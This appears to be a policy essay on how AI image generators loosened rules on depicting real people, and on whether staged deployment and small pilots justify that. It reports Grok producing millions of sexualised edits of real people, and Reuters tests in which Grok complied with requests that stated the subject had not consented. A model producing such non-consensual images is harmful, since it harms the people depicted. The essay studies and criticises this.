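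Fakes like those the Brennan Center tested also circulated. In June, *This image of blue-haired ‘California voter’ is AI-generated* (Tuquero, 2026) debunked a picture of a person supposedly stuffing a California ballot box. The picture was similar to one of the scenes the Brennan Center researchers had produced with the generators.

It is much less clear how common such pictures were. By 26 October, according to EconoTimes, NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms across 12 platforms, and 14 of the claims alleged election fraud. These claims may not all have involved AI, and the count doesn't measure how many voters saw or believed them. False stories also don't need pictures. In October OpenAI reported an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to write almost 100 fabricated articles and invent their reporters, and had placed the articles with real news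 outlets.

The generators would make convincing election fakes on request, and people circulated some. Nobody has shown that these pictures changed many votes, or that a narrower or broader rule at one company would have made much difference to how many circulated.

### Three retreats

Companies have reversed their policies most quickly on pictures of identifiable people. Among the products below, only Sora 2 replaced a ban with a finer rule. Its developer, OpenAI, had restricted depictions of real people since 2022. Grok's photo editing and Meta's Muse Image were permissive from launch, so they are better evidence of what happens without a ban than of how a carefully narrowed ban would work.

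| Feature | Opened | First restriction | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures in Sora 2 | 30 September 2025 | 16 October 2025 | Estates can opt out |
| Grok edits of photos on X | Late December 2025 | 9 January 2026 | No edits of real people into revealing clothing |
| Public Instagram accounts in Muse Image | 7 July 2026 | By 10 July 2026 | Feature withdrawn |

### Sora 2, Martin Luther King Jr. and Bryan Cranston

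Under Sora 2's rules, living people were supposed to appear only if they had enrolled through the cameo feature. OpenAI also allowed videos of dead historical figures, who could not enrol. It had been stricter with DALL·E 3, whose safeguards had replaced Nelson Mandela with an anonymous politician.

Users soon made crude and racist videos of Martin Luther King Jr. His daughter Bernice publicly asked people to stop, and Zelda Williams made the same request about videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014. On 16 October 2025, 16 days after the app's launch, OpenAI and King's estate said in a joint statement that the company had paused videos of King at the estate's request. OpenAI said it would strengthen its safeguards for historical figures, and that representatives of other historical figures could also ask it to stop depicting them.

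The new rule allowed depictions of dead people unless their estate or family opted out, while living people still had to opt in. Opting out works reasonably well for King, whose estate has lawyers and a long record of defending his image, but it does little for a historical figure with no estate or a family that hasn't heard of Sora. It is also hard to say when someone becomes historical. A rule that refers only to historical figures treats Robin Williams's grieving children the same as Napoleon's descendants, though their interests have little in common.

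OpenAI didn't publish a count of the videos of King, so there is no good measure of the harm. But the company could have foreseen the problem. The public-figure rule for DALL·E 2 had raised questions about dead celebrities within hours of its announcement in 2022, and OpenAI didn't need user data to know that some users would make racist videos of a civil rights leader.

The dispute over actors was different, because the rule was already strict and the filter failed to enforce it. Bryan Cranston, who had not enrolled, appeared in Sora videos soon after the launch and took the matter to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. In a joint statement with Cranston, the union and several talent agencies on 20 October, OpenAI expressed regret for the videos and said it had strengthened its protection of people's voices and likenesses, but it did not change the rule.

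OpenAI didn't say how often its filter allowed likenesses of people who had never enrolled, either before or after the fix. Cranston waited almost three weeks for a public remedy, even with the support of a union and some of Hollywood's largest agencies. A private person whose likeness got past the same filter would have had only the app's report button.

### Grok and the edited photos on X

Grok had been permissive about images since X first offered image generation in August 2024, when Michigan Public contrasted it with ChatGPT's refusals. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users use Grok to edit photos posted there. Large numbers of people used it to put women into bikinis or transparent clothing, often in public replies, so the altered picture appeared under the woman's own post.

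The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images of people on X over 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period, which it classified with the help of an AI tool. The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of the roughly 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days were sexualised images of women.

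| Estimate | Period | Sexualised images | Share of all images | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days | About 3.0 million | About 65% | About 270,000 |
| New York Times | 9 days | At least 1.8 million | About 41% | About 200,000 |

The gap probably reflects different definitions, since the newspaper counted only women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate didn't examine the prompts or the original photos, so its total includes pictures of invented people and pictures people made of themselves. Even if only one in ten showed a real person who hadn't consented, that would be about 300,000 images in 11 days.

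These are by far the largest numbers for any case in this history, but the missing ban was only one cause. The button was next to other people's photos, so users didn't need to save and upload a picture. An audience saw the results immediately, and copying a reply that had worked for someone else took a few seconds. From September 2022, OpenAI's DALL·E 2 also let users edit photos of people, but it had filters against sexual content and no public feed, and researchers know of no abuse there on a comparable scale.

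On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation in replies to paying subscribers, though people could still use the separate Grok app. The British prime minister's office objected that this merely made creating unlawful images a premium service. On 14 January, about three weeks after the button had appeared, X said it would stop Grok from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also said it would block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal.

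Regulators were moving at the same time:

- Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January.
- Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January.
- California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, and two days later demanded that xAI stop producing such images.
- The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

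X announced its stricter rule within days of the first national blocks, which suggests that outside pressure mattered. But the company also faced public anger and bad press that week, so the change can't be attributed to regulators alone.

The new rule didn't work well at first. After the announcement, nine Reuters reporters tested Grok by uploading fully clothed photos of themselves and colleagues and asking for sexualised or humiliating versions. In many prompts they stated that the person had not consented, which should be enough for any competent filter to block the request. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 prompts (82%), and for 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round in late January. The samples are small and the reporters were trying to get a bad result, but ChatGPT and Gemini did not produce such images from equivalent prompts.

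X's rule restricted only edits that showed real people in revealing clothing. As written, it resembles the more specific rules that OpenAI and Google had adopted by then. But OpenAI already had filters against sexual content when it first allowed edits to photos of people, whereas X announced this restriction only after Grok had posted millions of images.

### Meta's Muse Image

Meta launched its image generator, Muse Image, on 7 July 2026. Users could mention any public Instagram account in a prompt and get AI images of its owner. Meta included public accounts by default, without their owners' permission. Moon (2026) reports in *Meta deactivates feature that let you generate AI images* that the company had switched the feature off by 10 July.

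The feature had about the same reach as Sora's "everyone" setting, which let strangers put a person into their videos. But Sora users had to make a recording and choose that setting. People with public Instagram accounts had agreed only to let strangers see their photos, perhaps years before AI could generate new images from them. Their accounts might also include pictures of friends or children who had never consented to anything.

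Meta withdrew the feature entirely instead of keeping it for people who switched it on. This was quicker and left no doubt about who was covered. Three days is also too short to learn much about misuse. The withdrawal is therefore better evidence that the default was unacceptable than that the images did serious damage.

All three companies acted within about three weeks of opening the feature, and Meta acted much faster than X. But Grok's users made so many images in the first two weeks that even pulling back quickly would have been too late for a great many people.

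### Which laws limit further loosening?

Sexual images of real people are the main area in which the law now restricts developers and platforms.

| Law | What it does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Bans publishing intimate images, including AI-made ones, without consent; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Crime since May 2025; removal duty since 19 May 2026 |
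| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Bans creating or requesting intimate images of adults without consent | Offence in force since February 2026 |
| EU directive on violence against women | Requires member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes publicly without consent | States have until June 2027 |
| Amendment to the EU AI Act | Bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent or child abuse material | Negotiators agreed on it in May 2026, to apply from 2 December 2026 |

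The Take It Down Act targets people who publish images and the platforms that host them. A picture that stays in a private chat with an image generator has not been published, so the act puts little direct pressure on a developer that only generates images. It matters more to a company like X, which hosts what its own generator makes. The act's definition of an intimate image also requires nudity or sexual conduct, so many of Grok's bikini edits would probably fall outside it. The British offence is broader because it covers creating an image, and its definition includes people shown only in their underwear.

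The EU amendment applies to developers most directly. The version negotiators agreed on bans systems built for this purpose and general systems sold without reasonable safety measures against it. A developer that replaces a ban on editing photos of people with a finer rule will therefore need to show that its filters are reasonable. Nobody yet knows what error rate a regulator would accept. In OpenAI's tests, Sora 2's filters missed 1.6% of unsafe sexual videos with a real person's likeness. In a popular product, that rate could mean thousands of videos.

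Fakes without sexual content face fewer limits. In the United States, free-speech law protects much political satire, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws against election deepfakes, one of them on free-speech grounds. OpenAI supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a federal bill that would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. It also supports the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a federal right over digital copies of their voice and likeness. State law already protects some people against commercial use of their likeness. In a 1982 case about plastic busts of Martin Luther King Jr., Georgia's highest court ruled that this protection can continue after a person's death.

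California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, takes a different approach. It lets developers decide what their generators may draw but requires them to put a digital label in each image and offer a free tool for detecting it. The labels help only if someone checks for them, and Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots don't check. Norden pointed out to Hendrix that the law doesn't require one company's labels to be readable by another company's tools, so a voter who asks ChatGPT about a picture from Gemini may still get the wrong answer.

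## Is loosening in stages a sound way to deploy?

OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for its approach to launches such as Sora's, in which it releases a product in steps and adjusts the rules based on how people use it. Starting with strict rules is usually safer than starting with loose ones. But a first stage with no apparent problems is a good reason to loosen a rule only if the developer would have noticed problems and acted on them.

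### How the practice began

OpenAI's first prominent staged release was GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse, so it released the smallest of four versions first. That version had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out nine months after the first.

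*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did in those nine months. Four outside institutions studied the model, including a centre on terrorism that explored how extremists could use it. OpenAI also monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It sorted possible abusers into three tiers: people with little skill, programmers who could build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. OpenAI found no direct misuse on public forums. Some people discussed misuse, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by May.

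The team thought staging had mainly affected abusers with low or moderate skills, and admitted it could see little of what state agencies were doing. It had also found it hard to weigh benefits against harms before publication. Students at two universities had replicated GPT-2, and one group published its version, so OpenAI's delay could gain only limited time.

OpenAI couldn't take back any version of GPT-2 it had released, because people could download each one. It kept the later DALL·E and Sora models on its own servers, where it could tighten or loosen the rules. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) stresses that once a model's weights (its learned parameters) are public, the developer can't revoke existing copies and by default can't see how people use them.

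*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, of which staged release is the second most closed. The time between stages is for researching possible harms, which generally takes weeks or months and sometimes years. In 2022, Stability AI tried to stage the release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by running it on its own servers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

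### The case for starting strict

Defenders of staging argue that real use reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives an example from GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for risks such as political disinformation, and had capped the length of generated text because earlier propagandists had written long articles. A pilot with longer text showed that the cap had little effect on violations. OpenAI also caught people using GPT-3 to promote dubious medical products and to roleplay racist fantasies, uses it hadn't expected to be so common.

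Stages also limit the harm from early mistakes. If one user in 1,000 would abuse a new feature, a pilot with 1,000 users will typically include about one abuser, while a launch to 1.5 million people will include about 1,500.

Starting with a strict rule also lets a developer loosen it later. A developer can lift a ban on face uploads next month, but if it allows them from the start, it can't recall the fakes people have already made. On this view, relaxing a rule isn't admitting that the old one was wrong. Jang wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that updating policies after real-world feedback "isn't failure; that's the point of iterative deployment".

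By early 2025 OpenAI was making the stronger claim that it expected AI to progress gradually, with developers learning from each system how to make the next one safe. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at all mental tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. That belief justified "outsized caution" with earlier systems, and OpenAI gave the GPT-2 delay as an example.

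Miles Brundage, who had helped run the GPT-2 release and later left OpenAI, disputed this history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his reply that the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and had nothing to do with expecting a sudden jump. The 2019 report supports him, since it attributes the delay to fears of fake news and spam. Brundage worried that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof to its critics, so that the company would "just keep shipping" unless they had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

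A developer can loosen image rules in stages under either burden of proof. It can keep a ban until there is good evidence that a looser rule is safe, or it can loosen the rule and wait for evidence of harm. Both count as iterative deployment, but the second puts many more people at risk.

### What can a small pilot rule out?

A pilot in which nothing goes wrong can still miss a rare harm. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how common such a harm could be. If the harm occurs with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if n trials produce no cases, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Drug regulators rely on this rule when a suspected side effect doesn't appear in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

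Sora's early access programme had roughly 300 users and 500,000 requests, so an estimate of its misuse rate depends heavily on whether n counts users or requests. OpenAI didn't say how many requests involved serious misuse, so suppose that none did.

| What counts as one trial | Number of trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A request | 500,000 | 6 per million requests |
| A user | 300 | 1 in 100 users |

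The bound for users is nearly useless, even though the bound for requests sounds excellent. If 1 in 100 users were abusers, a product with a million users would have 10,000 of them.

The bound for users is the better guide here because one person's requests are far from independent. Someone who doesn't want to make fake nudes of a colleague on their first request won't want to on their 1,700th.

Dentists have faced the same problem. In *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues (2017) found no bad reactions among 2,424 children who received 10,249 treatments. But a child who tolerates the first treatment will probably tolerate the fourth, so the team calculated the upper bound on the risk of a reaction under different assumptions. It was 0.035% if each treatment was independent and 0.148% if all of a child's treatments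 would have the same outcome.

The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar one person's trials are. The children had about four treatments each, so the correction could raise the bound by at most a factor of about four. Sora's testers made so many requests each that even a ρ of 0.01 would raise the bound from 6 to more than 100 per million requests.

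The rule of three also assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly they looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A North Carolina programme had treated more than 250,000 children with no reported reactions, but it relied on medical staff to take the time to report them. Garcia's study was much smaller but is arguably better evidence, because the team phoned parents after each treatment and reached them 83% of the time.

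A report button in an app works like the North Carolina programme. A developer could come closer to the phone calls by having people review a random sample of finished pictures, including those that no filter flagged, though reviewers would still find it hard to judge consent.

Defenders can reply that nobody should rely on one small pilot. Red teamers look for rare harms deliberately, and each larger stage can give a tighter bound. This is a good reply, but tighter bounds take time. To get the bound down to 1 in 10,000 users, a developer needs 30,000 users and no detected abuse. In May 2022, OpenAI announced that it would add up to 1,000 new DALL·E 2 users a week. Reaching 30,000 at that pace would have taken about 30 weeks, but OpenAI began inviting a million people after nine weeks.

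### Trusted testers and newer models

A larger test group doesn't help much if a developer picks testers it trusts. OpenAI gave DALL·E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in March 2022. Sora's early users were mostly visual artists, designers and film-makers. The rule of three applies only to people like those in the sample, and these samples left out most of the people a developer should worry about.

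Such testers also give one-sided advice. Artists told OpenAI that a visible watermark got in the way of their work, so it let paying users download Sora videos without one, although the files still carried a metadata label. The company also concluded that it would have to give artists more freedom on some sensitive subjects than ChatGPT's users had. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but a developer that relies on artists as testers will hear very little from people whom an unmarked video might fool.

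The obvious remedy is to admit small numbers of ordinary users early, which makes the sample more realistic. OpenAI learned about the medical spam because it had let real customers use GPT-3, and in May 2022 it started admitting people from DALL·E 2's waitlist. Patient abusers may still behave well while they know the company is watching closely.

Evidence from a pilot also becomes less reliable as models change. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, but he doubted that OpenAI's releases would always fit that description. Some evidence about image generators is already out of date. Scientific errors made DALL·E 3's weapons diagrams fairly harmless in 2023,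 but such errors were no longer a safeguard by 2026.

A developer can reduce this problem by rerunning its old tests on every new model. A pilot that measures what people try to do should also stay useful for longer than one that measures only what the model can draw. A better model makes a fake of an ex-partner more convincing, but it probably doesn't change how many people want to make one.

Changing one thing at a time also helps. On the same day in March 2025, OpenAI introduced a new image generator and loosened its rule on public figures. If misuse had risen soon afterward, the company would have struggled to tell whether the new model or the looser rule had caused it.

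### Who takes part in the experiment?

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". He was talking about advanced AI in general, but the complaint applies especially to images of people, because those most at risk aren't the product's users.

The dental trials had safeguards that pilots of image generators lack. Researchers asked each child's parents about reactions, a clinician assessed every reported event, and a safety board oversaw all three trials. In an image generator pilot, the tester agrees to the terms, but the people in the tester's photos may never find out that the pilot exists.

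This also distorts the feedback meant to guide the rules. Users who miss a feature write to the company, as DALL·E users did in 2022, but people in fake pictures often don't know there is anything to complain about. So a developer that simply responds to the messages it receives will tend to loosen too much.

OpenAI wrote in 2022 that a user's interests and society's may diverge. Its example was automated copywriting, which can help the people who publish the text but make online information worse for everyone else.

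The best reply is that people have always drawn and photographed others without asking, and a president shouldn't be able to veto a cartoon. That is convincing for political satire but not for sexual images of a classmate. Defenders can rightly add that a pilot exposes fewer people than a full launch, but it doesn't give those people a say, whereas Sora's enrolment system did to some extent.

### Does competition push rules only one way?

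A company that loosens its rules may find it hard to tighten them again while its rivals stay permissive. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to change its safety requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar protections. If every company did this, the least careful one could set the standard for all. OpenAI's policy concerned severe risks rather than memes, but the commercial pressure is at least as direct for memes, because a user can take a refused request to another generator in seconds.

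Image rules have sometimes tightened, so their history doesn't support the strongest version of this worry. OpenAI extended its ban on public figures in June 2022, enforced it more strictly with DALL·E 3, and added rules on biology and election pictures in 2026. Competition can also reward caution. In 2022 PetaPixel wrote that OpenAI was positioning itself as more "brand-friendly" than Midjourney or Stable Diffusion, and an advertiser has good reason to avoid a generator known for deepfakes.

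But tightening a rule and loosening one seem to require different amounts of evidence. OpenAI usually tightened a rule after a new danger had appeared or the public had complained. It lifted the ban on face uploads based on user requests and on filter improvements for which it published no figures. This resembles the lopsided burden of proof that Brundage later described.

### Do bans matter when open models lack them?

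The most common argument against strict rules is that anyone who wants a fake can download Stable Diffusion, so a ban at OpenAI or Google only inconveniences honest users.

Kapoor and colleagues focus on the marginal risk of an open model, meaning the extra harm it enables beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology. When they reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including non-consensual intimate imagery, they found that most studies hadn't clearly measured marginal risk. By the same reasoning, when a developer drops a ban from a closed generator, only the abuse that wouldn't have happened otherwise counts against the change.

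People have alternatives to restricted generators. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants built to depict particular people, from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Users had downloaded these variants about 15 million times since November 2022. Making one took as few as 20 photos and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. In a detailed sample of 2,000, 96% depicted women. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) counts nearly 200 "nudifying" programs that people without technical skills can use within minutes.

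These figures show that a ban at one company won't stop a determined abuser, but they don't measure how many people give up when the easiest tool blocks their request. Hawkins and colleagues note that output filters often make such images harder to create with closed models.

The best evidence on ease of use comes from Grok. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted 311,762 images on X in the nine days before 31 December 2025 and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. They estimate that the later images included at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women. That is almost six times the number of images of any kind in the earlier period, so on their estimate such pictures increased at least that much.

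Stable Diffusion and the nudifying programs were available throughout both periods, so a lack of alternatives can't explain the jump. Most of the people who made these pictures evidently hadn't been making them at that rate with other tools. Before the jump, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is rough because videos take more work than still images, but the difference in scale is very large.

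Other things changed besides ease of use. On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls X, posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, which gave the feature huge publicity. The results also appeared in public, so people could copy each other. When X limited image creation to paying users in early January, the number of images fell significantly. That suggests a modest obstacle can matter a good deal, although many people might have lost interest or been put off by the outcry anyway.

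No controlled study seems to separate these effects. A developer could run one fairly easily by requiring a random half of its users to take an extra step, such as confirming that the people pictured have consented, and comparing how often reviewers find abuse in each half.

Solaiman and colleagues predicted the general pattern in 2019, when they warned that easy interfaces let unskilled people do harm. How much an easy interface matters depends on the kind of harm. One skilled person can forge a photo that fools a million voters, and that person can use an open model if ChatGPT refuses. Harassment, by contrast, often involves many people who act on impulse and won't spend an evening installing software. A closed generator's ban on editing photos of real people into sexual images can therefore prevent a lot of abuse, even if its ban on fake photos of politicians prevents rather little.

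### When does a stage count as a test?

A stage tests a looser rule only if some result would stop the developer from going further. The developer should therefore state a numerical criterion beforehand, because without one it can call almost any result encouraging. For example, it could promise to open face uploads to everyone only if reviewers find fewer than one sexual edit of a real person per 10,000 users.

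Developers should also expand access only as fast as the evidence supports. If no abuse is detected among 3,000 users, the share who are abusers could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three. At that rate, 30,000 users would include 30 abusers, and 1.5 million would include 1,500. Expanding to 30,000 first lets the developer tighten the bound before expanding further.

The monitoring has to be able to detect the harm that justified the ban. A count of images flagged for nudity, for example, doesn't measure deception. For harms that depend on consent, the developer needs to hear from the people depicted, including those without an account.

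The developer must also be able to withdraw the feature quickly and everywhere. Keeping the model on its own servers makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. Conger and colleagues found that when X stopped Grok's public account from putting real people in bikinis, users could still generate sexual content in private through Grok's app and website.

Finally, somebody outside the company should be able to check the results. A developer gains users when it loosens an unpopular rule, so it has an incentive to read ambiguous evidence favourably. An outside board could review the criteria, a sample of the pictures and the error rates without publishing anyone's photos.

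### The face uploads of 2022

OpenAI's decision to allow face uploads in September 2022 is a good case to judge by these conditions, because the company had presented DALL·E 2's release as gradual and the model was already familiar.

| Condition | What OpenAI did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria stated beforehand | Published none | No |
| Exposure that grows with evidence | Admitted users in steps, but announced no pilot for uploads | Partly |
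| Monitoring for the feared harm | Filtered sexual, violent and political content, but had no clear way to check consent | Partly |
| A working way back | Kept the model on its own servers and had withdrawn the feature before | Yes |
| Outside scrutiny | Published no error rates or outside review of the change | No |

OpenAI may have had internal criteria, but it didn't share them, so readers couldn't have known in advance what result would keep the upload ban in place. In May, Jang had written only that the company hoped to admit people faster as it learned more and gained confidence.

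Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022) explains that the ban was meant to prevent deepfakes, so the harm to look for was fairly clear. The misuse figures from May were a poor guide to that harm because they covered users whom OpenAI had asked not to share realistic faces.

OpenAI probably had better evidence. If uploads worked in an earlier beta version, as The Decoder reported, a few thousand early users may have had access to them that spring, and OpenAI could have reported how those users used the feature. But even if none of 5,000 users had abused it, the rule of three would have allowed for an abuse rate of up to 3 in 5,000, or 900 of the 1.5 million users DALL·E had by late September.

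The number of users kept growing quickly after the change. OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reports more than 3 million users and more than 4 million images a day on 3 November, about six weeks later. That day the company also let outside programmers build DALL·E into their own products, which would have made any later withdrawal more disruptive.

The strongest part of the plan was that OpenAI could reverse it. The company had shown in June that it could turn uploads off, and it could have done so again within about a day of noticing a serious problem. That limits how long a mistake can last, but only if the company notices it. The plan's weak point was OpenAI's ability to detect pictures made without consent.

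Researchers know of no large-scale abuse of DALL·E 2 to make intimate images of particular people, so the decision may well have been right. But OpenAI published too little for outsiders to tell whether it had tested the new rule or just been lucky. It could fairly easily have run a better test by opening uploads to 30,000 randomly chosen users, having people review a random sample of their edits, and setting a limit on confirmed abuse before extending the feature to everyone. The surgeon and the families who wanted new backgrounds for their photos might have had to wait another month or two.
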